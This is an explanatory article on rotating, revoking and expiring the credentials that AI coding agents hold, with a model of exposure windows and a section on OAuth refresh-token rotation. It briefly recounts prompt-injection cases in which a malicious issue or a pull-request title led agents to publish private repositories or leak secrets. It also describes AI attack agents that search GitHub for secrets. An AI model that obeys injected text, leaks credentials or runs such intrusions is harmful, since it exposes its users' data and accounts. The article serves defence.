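# Credential rotation for AI agents: regular schedules and emergency replacement

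## What is credential rotation, and what credentials do AI agents hold?

Credential rotation means issuing a new credential, moving its users to it and making the old one invalid. A credential is any secret that proves to a service who is calling, such as a password, an API key, a token or a private key. A thief who copies one can usually use it until it expires or someone disables it. *Credential Rotation*, an entry in the D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques from the American research organisation MITRE, defines a procedure that keeps credentials "regularly changed or replaced to minimize the risk of unauthorized access". The entry covers changes made at fixed intervals and after specific events. Planned rotation follows a schedule, without any sign of a leak, while emergency rotation happens as soon as someone knows or suspects that a credential has leaked.

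MITRE's wording only implies what happens to the old credential. That is harmless for passwords, because setting a new one cancels the old one. But many services allow two API keys to work at the same time, so a replaced key that nobody has disabled still works for anyone who copied it.

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. They need a credential for almost every system they access, and they mostly use credentials that are already available. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists what a coding agent typically inherits from a developer's machine: an SSH key (a private key for logging in to servers), a GitHub token, a cloud profile and a token for publishing packages.

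### One agent and its four credentials

A coding agent on a developer's laptop, for example, might call a provider's language model, edit code on GitHub, deploy to a test server in the cloud and check the developer's email for bug reports.

An agent uses an API key to access its model. The key is a fixed string that identifies a program to a service and usually works until someone disables it. It is a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who has a copy, so a thief can run requests that the owner pays for. In October 2026 an intruder gained access to a system at OpenCode, whose hosted Console stores customers' model-provider keys. Some users then reported charges they could not explain, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). One man reported $281 on his OpenAI key and $168 on his Anthropic key, and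 another case involved $1,700. OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed".

A GitHub token lets its holder do whatever its permissions allow, often far more than the task needs. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, one token covered every repository its user could reach. A malicious issue in a public repository made an agent read the user's private repositories and publish their contents.

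In the cloud, the agent takes on a role, which is a named set of permissions. To use the role, it presents the developer's stored cloud login and receives temporary credentials rather than a permanent key. The login is a root credential, the longer-lived credential or identity that a program uses to obtain short-lived tokens. A thief who steals the temporary credentials can read data or start servers until they expire, while one who steals the login can also fetch new credentials.

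The agent reaches the email account through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application access without giving it a password. The agent sends an access token with each request. This token usually lasts minutes or hours, and the agent gets new ones by using a longer-lived refresh token. The refresh token is the root credential here, and anyone who holds it can read the developer's mail, including password-reset links from other services. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, logs in the same way. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) reports that its access tokens last about 60 minutes and warns that someone with a stolen refresh token can get new ones from another machine.

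### Rotation, revocation, expiry and suspension

Suppose the developer suspects that the GitHub token has leaked. Revoking the token makes it invalid before it would expire, whether or not anyone issues a new one. Any later request that uses it fails, including the agent's. Rotating the token also replaces it. The developer creates a second token, puts it wherever the agent and its scripts read the first, and then revokes the first.

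Revoking a credential before its replacement is in place can interrupt service. After an intrusion in May 2026, Composio (2026), which connects agents to outside services, revoked 5,241 API keys from a cache that the attacker had probably reached. It acknowledged that this might have caused downtime for customers. MITRE's entry includes the same caution.

A credential expires automatically at a time the issuer sets when creating it, so the email access token stops working within the hour even if no one suspects a problem. Lifetimes vary widely, even within one product. Claude Code can also generate a token for automated build systems that, according to Netwrix, works from any machine for up to a year.

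Suspension reversibly stops an agent or its access while someone investigates the cause of a problem. Halting the agent's process on the laptop doesn't stop a thief who has copied its GitHub token, but blocking the token at GitHub stops both the agent and the thief.

Deleting a stored copy of a credential does not revoke it, although the two are easy to confuse. The Hacker News pointed out that removing a key from OpenCode's Console did not revoke it. A spending limit in Console could not cap the thief's use of the key either, because Console tracks only the requests that pass through it. Some tools do delete and revoke a credential in one step. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, logging out after one type of sign-in removes the credential from the machine and revokes it.

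### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from a credential's leak until it stops working. For the example agent's GitHub token it might run like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Leak: a malicious package copies the token from a configuration file |
| Monday, 09:20 | First misuse: the thief downloads a private repository |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | Detection: the developer notices an unfamiliar address in the access log |
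| Wednesday, 16:00 | Revocation: the developer disables the token at GitHub |

A faster response could have shortened only the last two hours of the 55-hour window, because nobody knew there was a problem during the first 53. Planned rotation is meant for those earlier hours, since it can close a window that no one has noticed. How much time it saves depends on the schedule and on how soon the thief acts.

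Exposure windows in real incidents are harder to measure. OpenCode dated the intrusion to the night of October 16 and emailed affected users the next morning, but it did not say when the unauthorised access had begun. The end also varied by user, because each window closed when that user revoked the key at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A longer intrusion ran through Context.ai, the maker of an AI productivity tool that an employee of the web-hosting company Vercel had connected to a work Google account. According to Trend Micro's timeline, the attacker stole the employee's OAuth token in about March 2026 and first used it that month. The attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems in March and April. Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 May* (2026) says the access had lasted two months by April, which fits Trend Micro's dates only if the count starts with the malware infection that began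 the attack in February. According to Pellera, the access lasted because nobody had revoked the token, and password resets made no difference because the access came through a grant to an application and did not use the password.

Thieves may also reuse stolen credentials later. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that an intruder got into 73 Microsoft repositories with secrets allegedly stolen a month earlier, which no one had rotated. Finding leaked credentials no longer takes much human effort. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers' agents that searched GitHub for the secrets that OAuth applications use to identify themselves, then used those applications to act inside the affected organisations.

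### Where copies of the credentials lie

Revoking the token at GitHub disables every copy. It still matters where the copies are stored, because a thief may have read the token in any of those places, and the replacement will soon be stored in them too.

Agents' credentials are often kept in environment variables and configuration files. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Agents often reach GitHub or a database through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that these servers commonly take their credentials from environment variables or command-line arguments, which the host application fills from a file. On macOS, every user and process on the machine could read the file that Anthropic's Claude Desktop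 created. Netwrix, which examined 14 AI tools, notes that a single such file can contain tokens for GitHub, Azure DevOps and Slack along with a database password. For Cline, one of those tools, the editor's settings-sync feature also uploads the file to GitHub's cloud.

Static credentials are still the norm in these files. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Ganesan also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

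An agent's own login is sometimes better protected. Claude Code stores it in the encrypted Keychain on macOS. On Linux it uses a plaintext file that only the user's account may read, and SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* found access tokens for connected MCP servers in that file too. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes storing the login for its coding agent, Codex, in either the operating system's credential store or a plaintext file that users should "treat like a password". File permissions keep other accounts from reading these files, but a malicious program started by the developer can still read them because it runs as the same user.

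A second set of copies comes from the conversation. A credential spreads once it enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from at a given moment. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key pasted into a prompt is copied into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. A hostile instruction or an ordinary model error later causes the key to be disclosed or misused, and if the key is long-lived, a thief can reuse it well outside the original session. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), which covers 230,935 recorded sessions of a cybersecurity agent, reports OpenAI project keys in prompts from 112 users, Anthropic keys from 19 and AWS keys from 8.

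Credentials can also enter an agent's records without anyone pasting them. If a tool reads a file of secrets or a command prints one, Claude Code writes the value to a plaintext transcript, as Anthropic's documentation warns. By default, the program deletes transcripts after 30 days. That limit does not apply to saved memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, or to diagnostic snapshots a user can take of the running process, which contain any credentials the process held. Agents may also publish credentials. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 strings that matched the pattern of an API key in posts and comments by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count was based only on format, so the strings may not have been working keys.

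The remaining copies are on other companies' machines. Gateways such as OpenCode's Console and Composio store customers' keys to make calls for them, and so do some monitoring services. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* describes an intrusion at an AI evaluation platform that held customers' model-provider keys. The agent also sends its context to whoever runs the model. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three such hosts, which would have exposed any keys in those prompts.

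Developers can keep the credential away from the agent altogether, so that rotation means changing the secret in one place. Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's vault, in which the agent names a connection and a separate component adds the credential to the outgoing request. A GitHub call succeeded without the credential appearing in the environment variables, files or request headers that the agent's code could see. All 16 of their probes gave the expected results, though this was a small test by the vendor's own staff. Anthropic also routes GitHub authentication through a proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions to keep the credential away from the agent.

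### How an agent differs from an ordinary service account

Programs had credentials long before agents did. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. A typical one belongs to a backup job that reads the same database and writes to the same store every night. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such pre-programmed workflows with those of agents, which choose their actions according to the task and what they read along the way. This makes it harder to spot an anomaly, meaning agent or credential activity that departs from what the task or past behaviour would lead one to expect. Opening a mailbox would clearly be an anomaly for the backup job, but the example agent does it every day.

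The agent also reads text written by strangers. Some of it may be prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. An attacker can put it in an issue, a web page or an emailed bug report, and can cause a leak of secrets without breaking into a machine. Ganesan describes a 2026 case in which a crafted pull-request title led several coding agents in automated build systems to leak the repository's secrets. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports a weakness of this type in Claude Code's GitHub integration.

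An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent's access without stealing its credential. When the malicious issue made an agent publish private repositories, the agent used its own token. Rotating the token would not have helped by itself, since the agent would have received the new one and could have read the same issue again. The right first step in such a case is suspension. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that vaults have the same limitation, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive action that its connection permits.

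The number of connections also matters because an agent links services that were previously separate. An instruction that arrives by email can lead to a change on GitHub or in the cloud. Each MCP server adds another party to trust, as does each skill, an installable package of instructions and often code that extends what an agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* notes that agents may also start sub-agents, in chains that operators cannot always see. This complicates rotation because a sub-agent that received the old token when it started will keep using it until someone restarts the sub-agent or the service rejects the token.

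Finally, a service account appears in logs under its own name, while an agent often appears under a person's name. OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes tokens that let Codex run unattended and that represent the user who created them. An investigator then has to work out whether an action came from the developer, the agent or someone who stole the token.

### What rotation cannot undo

Rotation prevents further use of the old credential but cannot recover data already taken. In May 2026 a GitHub employee installed a malicious editor extension that collected developer secrets, and Pellera reports that the group behind it copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories and offered them for sale for more than $50,000. New credentials would stop further copying, but the group would still have the repositories it copied.

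Stolen data can also contain other credentials. If the thief in the timeline above found a deployment key in the private repository, that key still works after Wednesday at 16:00, and its exposure window has been open since Monday morning.

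## How much does regular rotation limit the use of a stolen credential?

Regular rotation seldom stops a thief who acts quickly. It mainly limits how long a stolen credential keeps working when nobody notices the leak. In the timeline above, only a rotation within the 20 minutes between the leak and the first misuse would have kept the thief from downloading the private repository. But if the developer had never looked at the access log, the next planned rotation would have ended the thief's access. Without planned rotation, the token might have worked for years.

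### A model of the exposure window

Suppose that every credential is replaced and stops working after a fixed time T, and that a leak is equally likely at any moment before then. The thief can use the credential for anywhere from almost no time to nearly all of T, depending on when it leaks. The average is T/2, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

Rotation prevents all harmful use of a stolen credential only if the credential expires before the thief first misuses it. If a is the time from the leak to that first misuse and T is the credential's lifetime, this happens in a/T of cases. With a at five minutes, a figure from an intrusion described below, a 90-day schedule (129,600 minutes) prevents harmful use in 5/129,600 of cases, which is about 0.004%, or one in 26,000. A one-hour token prevents it in 5/60 of cases, or about 8%.

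Now suppose that someone detects the leak and revokes the credential after a delay d, where d is no longer than T. There are two cases:

- In a share d/T of leaks, planned rotation comes before the revocation. The window then lasts d/2 on average.
- In the remaining share, 1 − d/T, the revocation comes first and the window lasts the full d.

Weighting each case by its share gives the mean exposure window:

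(d/T) × (d/2) + (1 − d/T) × d = d − d²/2T

The last term, d²/2T, is how much the schedule shortens the mean window. If the developer revokes a 90-day key four hours after it leaks, the schedule saves 13 seconds. For the 55-hour delay in the GitHub example, it saves 42 minutes. If detection takes 60 days, it saves 20 days, a third of the window. The proportion saved is d/2T, so a schedule makes a noticeable difference only when detection takes a good part of the credential's life.

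| Credential's lifetime | Mean window if nobody detects the leak | Thefts forestalled if the thief needs 5 minutes | Mean window if the owner revokes after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8.3% | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.35% | 3 h 40 min |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.012% | 3 h 59 min 20 s |
| 90 days | 45 days | 0.004% | 3 h 59 min 47 s |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.001% | 3 h 59 min 57 s |

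In the one-hour row the token expires before anyone could revoke it, so the two windows are equal.

Suppose an organisation catches nine in ten leaks within four hours and never notices the tenth, and its keys last 90 days. The detected leaks add about 3.6 hours to the mean time a stolen key stays usable, and the undetected ones add 108 hours. Moving to 30-day keys would reduce the 108 hours to 36. Responding in one hour instead of four would cut the mean by only 2.7 hours.

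That comparison overstates the benefit of the schedule, because hours of exposure are a poor measure of harm. If a credential gives access to a fixed body of data, nearly all the damage may come at the start. A thief who copies a repository in the first five minutes may gain little from the next 44 days. With an API key that can be used to run up charges, or a token for a mailbox that receives new messages every day, the damage grows with time, so ending access after 45 days prevents much further damage.

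### Where the model is too generous

The formulas assume that the schedule holds. When some keys miss their date, the average gets worse faster than one might expect, because a leak at a random moment is more likely to hit a key during a long interval than during a short one. Suppose that half of a team's keys last 30 days and half last 150. The average lifetime is still 90 days, but the mean time left after a leak rises from 45 days to 65. (The general formula is the mean of T² divided by twice the mean of T.)

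Organizations often miss scheduled rotation dates. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, among customers using the company's product for managing machine credentials, 60.4% of flagged policy breaches were long-lived secrets that their owners had kept past the replacement date. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and replacing leaked credentials, and its customers may not be typical, but a schedule that is never carried out has no effect on T.

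The assumption that credentials leak at a random moment is also doubtful. Many leak when they are new, because that is when a developer pastes them into a configuration file or a prompt. The thief can then use the credential for the whole of T, twice the average in the model.

Regular rotation helps least when the leak stays open, because a schedule can end a thief's access only if the thief can't steal the new credential by the same route. If the malicious package is still on the developer's laptop, it can copy the new GitHub token from the same file as the old one. The thief then loses access only until the package reads the file again. If T is shortened from 90 days to one day, the thief collects 90 tokens over 90 days instead of one.

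### How quickly thieves act

The five-minute figure comes from the campaign Microsoft disclosed on November 5, 2026. The attackers' agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework that tests a system's security by having language models plan and carry out attacks on it. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), one agent began taking data from a victim's store of keys in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, five minutes after it started searching GitHub for a secret to sign in with. When a batch of requests failed, the agent took about 28 seconds to correct them.

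The five minutes in that case were counted from the start of the thief's search. The secret may have been public for days or years by then, so the full time from leak to theft was longer by an unknown amount. Setting a to five minutes in the model therefore assumes a thief who is already looking when the credential leaks. The case is also a single intrusion, and probably a fast one, since slow intrusions are less likely to be chosen as examples. Microsoft observed the activity in its own cloud, for which it also sells security products. The account in Help Net Security is a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee that argues for automated rotation.

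*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from October 28 Microsoft's researchers saw sign-ins to customers' cloud environments from a single IP address, using compromised application credentials that were still valid. In one case, the attackers took data from key stores and storage accounts.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated November 13, gives a slower figure, with some intrusions going from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI has no commercial interest in the figure, but it took it from another source, and "some intrusions" doesn't indicate how many were slower. The alert also reports that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and that a compromise affecting customers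 of ConnectWise Cloud Backup made more than 2,250 other organisations' environments accessible.

If a, the time the thief needs, is three hours, a credential replaced every 90 days expires before the thief finishes in 0.14% of thefts, and one that lasts 24 hours does so in 12.5%. A one-hour token would always expire first if the thief depended on it throughout and couldn't obtain another. But the FBI's figure covers a whole intrusion, and a thief may need the stolen credential for only a few minutes of it.

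Regular rotation works much better when thieves wait before using a stolen credential. The intruder who got into 73 Microsoft repositories allegedly used secrets stolen a month earlier. If thieves wait 30 days, a 90-day schedule would replace a third of the stolen credentials before they are used, and a 30-day schedule would replace all of them. Credentials also sit unnoticed in public code until someone searches for them, and rotation can still replace them before then.

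AI agents will probably shorten the wait. GitGuardian placed nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some of them in older versions of the files and on side branches. It then ran a build of the ARTEX agent that had no dedicated tool for finding secrets. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security. Help Net Security reports that the agent's general-purpose abilities were enough to find secrets. *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026) describes a deleted AWS key as easy for the AI to find, because Git keeps data that developers think they have deleted.

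The test shows that deleting a leaked key from the code may not hide it. It doesn't measure how soon a thief would find a real leak, because a small simulated repository is much easier to search than all of GitHub.

At these speeds, a person who takes four hours to respond is almost four hours too late. The FBI's announcement *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 5, 2026) advises organisations to revoke compromised credentials automatically and have staff review the revocations afterwards. It also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens. In the model, the first measure reduces d, and the second reduces T by a factor of hundreds or thousands, compared with a factor of four for moving from an annual schedule to a quarterly one.

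### How long leaked credentials keep working

Without a schedule, many leaked credentials keep working for years. GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had found and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. If the remaining credentials keep going out of use at that last year's rate, about 9% a year, half of them will still work more than seven years from now. If their owners had rotated them every 90 days, none would have worked past the spring of 2023.

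GitGuardian doesn't say how many credentials were in the set, and it has a commercial interest in finding that companies handle leaks badly. But its test is simple, since a credential either works or fails. The term "undetected" is harder to interpret, because GitGuardian automatically emails the committer when it finds a secret in a public commit, so many of the owners had probably been warned. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), also written by GitGuardian, attributes the delay to fear of breaking production systems. A leak that the owner knows about but doesn't fix has the same exposure window as one that nobody has found.

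For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security, which also sells secret scanning, searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories compiled to train language models. In July 2026 it tried every candidate credential against the service that had issued it, and 543,699 worked. It dated each leak by the last change to the earliest copy of the file that held the credential. The median leak was 784 days old, a tenth were older than 6.3 years, and the oldest dated from 2009.

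Truffle Security counted only the leaked credentials that still worked, so its figures can't show what share of leaked credentials remain valid, and they overstate how long a typical one does. But the snapshot closed on August 7, 2025, almost a year before the test, so all 543,699 credentials had been public for more than 350 days. An enforced rotation schedule of 90 days, or even 11 months, would have disabled every one of them before the test.

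Some of them may be harmless. The total includes 33,343 Google API keys, some of which may be for Google Maps. Truffle Security explains that Maps keys are meant to appear in web pages and have the same prefix as keys that give access to a paid AI model. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets have little impact. Even with a generous allowance for harmless credentials, hundreds of thousands would remain.

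A third set of figures comes close to a natural experiment because it concerns private keys tied to website certificates, which expire whether or not the owner does anything. GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys and matched about 45,000 of them (4.5%) to trusted certificates. Half of those keys had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025, only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid.

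Certificate owners did little to bring this about. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about the remaining cases, and fewer than 10% responded. Those certificates stopped being valid only when the authorities that had issued them revoked them. The drop to 2,600 isn't directly comparable with the 64% of API keys that survived, because the leaks happened at various dates and one key can serve several certificates. But it is consistent with the model's prediction that an expiry date imposed by the issuer eventually closes most leaks that owners ignore. However, a leaked key stays usable if the owner renews the certificate with the same private key, just as a leaked password does if its owner enters it again when asked for a new one.

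### Two NIST documents that appear to disagree

People who argue about rotation schedules often cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and both sides can find support there.

Supporters of regular rotation cite NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57 Part 1), which Elaine Barker revised in 2020. It defines a cryptoperiod as the time during which a key is authorised for use, and recommends that every key have one. Some of its reasons concern codebreaking. The longer a key encrypts data, the more material an analyst has to work with and the more time there is for heavy computation. Those reasons hardly apply to an API key or a GitHub token, which the agent sends with each request and doesn't use to encrypt anything. But a cryptoperiod also limits the damage if a key leaks and the time an intruder has to get past whatever protects the key, and these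 reasons do apply to such credentials.

NIST suggests longer rotation periods than many companies use, such as one or two years for authentication keys. It treats these periods as starting points and lists factors that should shorten or lengthen them, including the number of copies of the key, staff turnover and how new keys reach their users. An agent's token usually exists in many copies, so the first factor would call for a short period.

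The document also warns that where people distribute keys by hand and make mistakes, more frequent changes may increase the risk of exposure. To extend the model to this case, suppose that a credential leaks unnoticed once in ten years of ordinary use, and that each manual replacement has a 0.5% chance of leaking the new one, perhaps because someone pastes it into a chat. Both rates are invented for illustration. With a 90-day schedule, the expected number of leaks is 0.12 a year. With weekly replacement it rises to 0.36, because there are 52 chances a year to make the mistake. The share of time for which a thief holds a working credential still falls, from about 1.7% to 0.6%. But against thieves who need only five minutes, the number of leaks matters more than their length, so weekly rotation by hand could leave the agent's owner worse off. Automation removes most of the added risk, provided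 that the secret never passes through a person or an AI model's context during replacement.

Opponents of scheduled rotation cite the authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025), which bars services from making users change their passwords periodically. The previous edition, from 2017, only advised against this. The same passage of the 2025 edition requires services to force an emergency change when there is evidence of compromise.

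The *Digital Identity Guidelines* concern people who sign in to services, while *Recommendation for Key Management* concerns keys that machines generate. In the former, NIST opposes password expiry because users who expect to change a password soon choose a weaker one and then alter it predictably, for instance by raising a number at the end. An agent's API key is like a password in that the caller presents it as a string, but like a cryptographic key in that a machine generates it. The case against password expiry extends to API keys if it rests on how a secret is used, but not if it rests on how the secret is created.

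### Do the findings on password expiry apply to random keys?

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) studied whether a forced change locks out someone who has the old password. It used the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at a university that required a change every three months. The researchers wrote a program that learned how users transform an old password into a new one and tried the most likely transformations first. For 17% of accounts, the program found the next password from an earlier one in fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on a live login page. With a stolen file of hashed passwords, which allows rapid guessing without contacting the service, it broke 41% of the new passwords in about three seconds each.

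If a thief recovers the new password after 41% of changes, as in these results, the model's mean window for a 90-day schedule rises from 45 days to about 108. The window is longer in practice, because users who change their passwords in predictable ways will probably keep doing so.

This finding applies only to secrets that a person made up. When a service generates keys at random, as GitHub does with its tokens, the old key contains no information about the new one, so the chance of deriving it is effectively zero and the mean window goes back to 45 days. But agents' configuration files often contain database passwords, and if a developer replaces one ending in "Q3" with one ending in "Q4", an attacker who has the old password can easily guess the new one. Generating those passwords at random too would fix this.

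*Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2015) considers an attacker who doesn't have the password and must guess it. If the attacker can try every possible password over k periods and the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If the user picks a new random password at the start of every period, the attacker can try only 1/k of the possibilities before each change and may miss every time. The chance of success over k periods is then 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which approaches 63% as k grows. Expiry therefore reduces the attacker's chance from 100% to 63% at best, and Chiasson and van Oorschot considered this a minor benefit given the burden on users.

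Regular rotation does not help protect a random key against guessing, because guessing is hopeless even if the key never changes. A key with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and someone who tried a trillion a second for 90 days would cover about two parts in 10²⁰ of them. This calculation does not apply to keys that have leaked.

Their other argument does apply to GitHub tokens as well as passwords. Someone who captures a credential can use it immediately, and can also set up another way in that still works after the credential is changed. This is the a/T result in different words. The FBI's alert on ARTEX reports that attackers created their own credentials after getting in, and rotating the original credential would not remove those.

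A large part of the case against password expiry was the burden it put on people. Nobody has to memorise an API key, so regular rotation won't lead users to choose weaker keys or write them on paper. Instead, engineers must find every program that uses the key and replace it without an outage. That is a real burden, but software can take over much of it, which was never possible with memorising passwords.

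| Argument against expiring passwords | Does it apply to random machine-generated keys? |
|---|---|
| Users choose new passwords that resemble the old ones | No, unless a person made up the secret |
| Expiry only slightly hinders guessing | It doesn't hinder guessing at all, but guessing is hopeless anyway |
| Thieves act before the password expires | Yes |
| Thieves set up other access before the change | Yes |
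| Frequent changes burden people | Yes, but the burden falls on engineers and software can reduce it |

The password research therefore gives no reason to think that rotating random keys makes them weaker. It does suggest that scheduled rotation is a poor defence against a thief who is already using the key.

### The case for keeping a schedule

Unknown leaks are the strongest reason to keep a regular schedule. Suppose a company's agents hold many credentials, each of which leaks unnoticed once in ten years on average. This rate is again invented, and it excludes leaks caused by the replacement itself. At any moment, thieves would hold about 1.2% of the credentials in use with a 90-day schedule and 4.8% with an annual one. If the company never rotates, the share keeps growing and reaches 33% after four years. As long as leaks are rare, the share is roughly the leak rate times half the credential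 lifetime, so halving the lifetime halves the share.

This matters more for agents than for older software, because a key that leaks through a transcript or a prompt triggers no alarm.

Regular rotation also protects against forgotten copies. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines that a malicious software package had searched for secrets, and found that each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A developer who tries to clean up will probably miss some of them, along with copies in backups, on old laptops and with former contractors. Rotation makes every copy useless at once, including those that nobody remembers. In the model, a is long in this case, so scheduled rotation has a good chance of happening before a thief finds a copy. The FBI's list of activity seen in ARTEX intrusions includes a case in which the attacker used unrotated authentication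 keys to forge an administrator's token.

The remaining argument for regular rotation is that it gives teams practice. GitGuardian maintains that it makes them treat a credential as something to manage throughout its life, instead of something they set up once. A team that replaced the agent's GitHub token last quarter already knows which scripts read it and how long the change takes, which a team that last replaced it three years ago would have to find out during an intrusion. In the model, practice reduces d for the leaks that people detect, and this matters far more than the 13 seconds that the schedule itself saves. GitGuardian has no figures comparing the response times of teams that rotate regularly with those of teams that don't, so the size of this benefit is a matter of judgement.

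How often to rotate a credential depends on how much work and risk each replacement involves. Annual rotation stops leaked credentials from working for years, as most of those found in public code do, according to GitGuardian's retests. Moving from annual to quarterly rotation cuts the average time that an undetected stolen credential keeps working from six months to 45 days. Each further step saves less time and, where people replace credentials by hand, adds more chances to leak the new key or break the agent. A company that can't yet automate rotation may do better to replace its most powerful credentials reliably every few months than to announce a monthly schedule for everything and miss it.

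Practice also has to include disabling the old key. Engineers who skip that step each quarter, in case something still uses the key, won't know what will fail when they have to revoke a key in a hurry.

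## How do short-lived tokens work for agents?

Access tokens expire quickly, so an agent depends on a longer-lived root credential to get new ones. Most of the mechanisms around short-lived tokens are meant to protect that root credential.

### From consent to refresh

The example agent's access to the developer's mailbox starts with a grant, the mail provider's record of what the developer has allowed the agent's software to do.

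1. The software opens the provider's consent page in a browser. Its request lists the permissions it wants, such as reading mail but not sending it, and includes a hash of a random value it has just generated.
2. The developer signs in on the provider's page, so the agent never handles the password, and approves the request. The provider sends a single-use code back to the software.
3. The software sends the code and the original random value to the provider's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The server checks the value against the hash, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. (The name for this check is PKCE, Proof Key for Code Exchange.) The server returns an access token and a refresh token.
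4. The agent sends the access token with every request to the mail service until the token expires, say after 60 minutes.
5. The software sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token. The developer doesn't have to be there.

The last two steps then repeat. An agent that runs all year refreshes 8,760 times after a single consent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to approve, while agents often act long after that person has left. The developer may have approved mailbox access in January with one task in mind, and the same grant still covers whatever the agent does with the mailbox in June.

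### Refresh-token rotation and the reuse alarm

In the simplest version of OAuth, the same refresh token can be reused, sometimes for months. A thief who copies it can fetch access tokens for just as long, while the owner's agent keeps working normally.

RFC 9700, the security guidance for OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2025, addresses this for software that can't keep a secret of its own, such as a program installed on a laptop. The authorisation server must either bind the refresh token to a key that the software holds or replace the token at every use. If it replaces the token, it marks the old one as spent but remembers which grant it belonged to. A theft then goes like this:

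| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent logs in | It receives access token A1, valid until 10:00, and refresh token R1 |
| 09:10 | A malicious package copies R1 | Nobody notices |
| 09:40 | The thief presents R1 | The server marks R1 as spent and gives the thief A2 and R2 |
| 10:00 | A1 expires and the agent presents R1 | The server recognises a spent token, revokes R2 and ends the grant |

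When the server received the spent token R1 at 10:00, it couldn't tell whether the agent or the thief had sent it, because either could have refreshed first. It therefore ends the grant for both, and the developer has to sign in again, which the thief can't do with a refresh token alone. If the server had only rejected R1, the agent would have been locked out while the thief still had R2, which worked.

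A2 may still work until 10:40, because many services check only an access token's signature and expiry time. In the worst case, the thief uses R1 just after the agent's last refresh and refreshes again just before the agent's next one, which gives the thief nearly two hours of access. That is far better than months of access, but a fast intruder needs much less time.

The alarm also depends on the agent using its refresh token again. If the developer closes the laptop for a two-week holiday, the thief can refresh every hour until the developer returns. If the developer has abandoned the agent without removing its grant, the alarm may never go off. A malicious package that is still on the laptop can also copy each new access token from the file and leave the refresh token alone, so nobody presents a spent refresh token.

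### How agents set off the alarm by accident

Suppose the coding agent starts two sub-agents that read the same token file. At 10:00 both find that A1 has expired, and both send R1. The server gives R2 and a new access token to whichever request arrives first, then treats the second request as theft and ends the grant. The second sub-agent gets no new token, and the first can read the mailbox only until its new access token expires, and may lose access sooner.

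A lost reply can also set off the alarm. For example, the server marks R1 as spent and sends R2, but the laptop's connection drops before R2 arrives. The agent still has only R1, so it sends R1 again, as a thief would. Restoring an old backup of the token file causes the same problem.

These accidents are rare for any one refresh, but agents refresh often. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in 10,000 goes missing. A hundred agents that refresh hourly would make 876,000 requests a year and set off about 88 false alarms. If each agent's refresh token also leaks once in ten years, and every leak triggers the alarm, there would be ten genuine alarms a year. About nine in ten alarms would then be false, and staff who get used to that will probably log the agent back in without checking whether its token was stolen.

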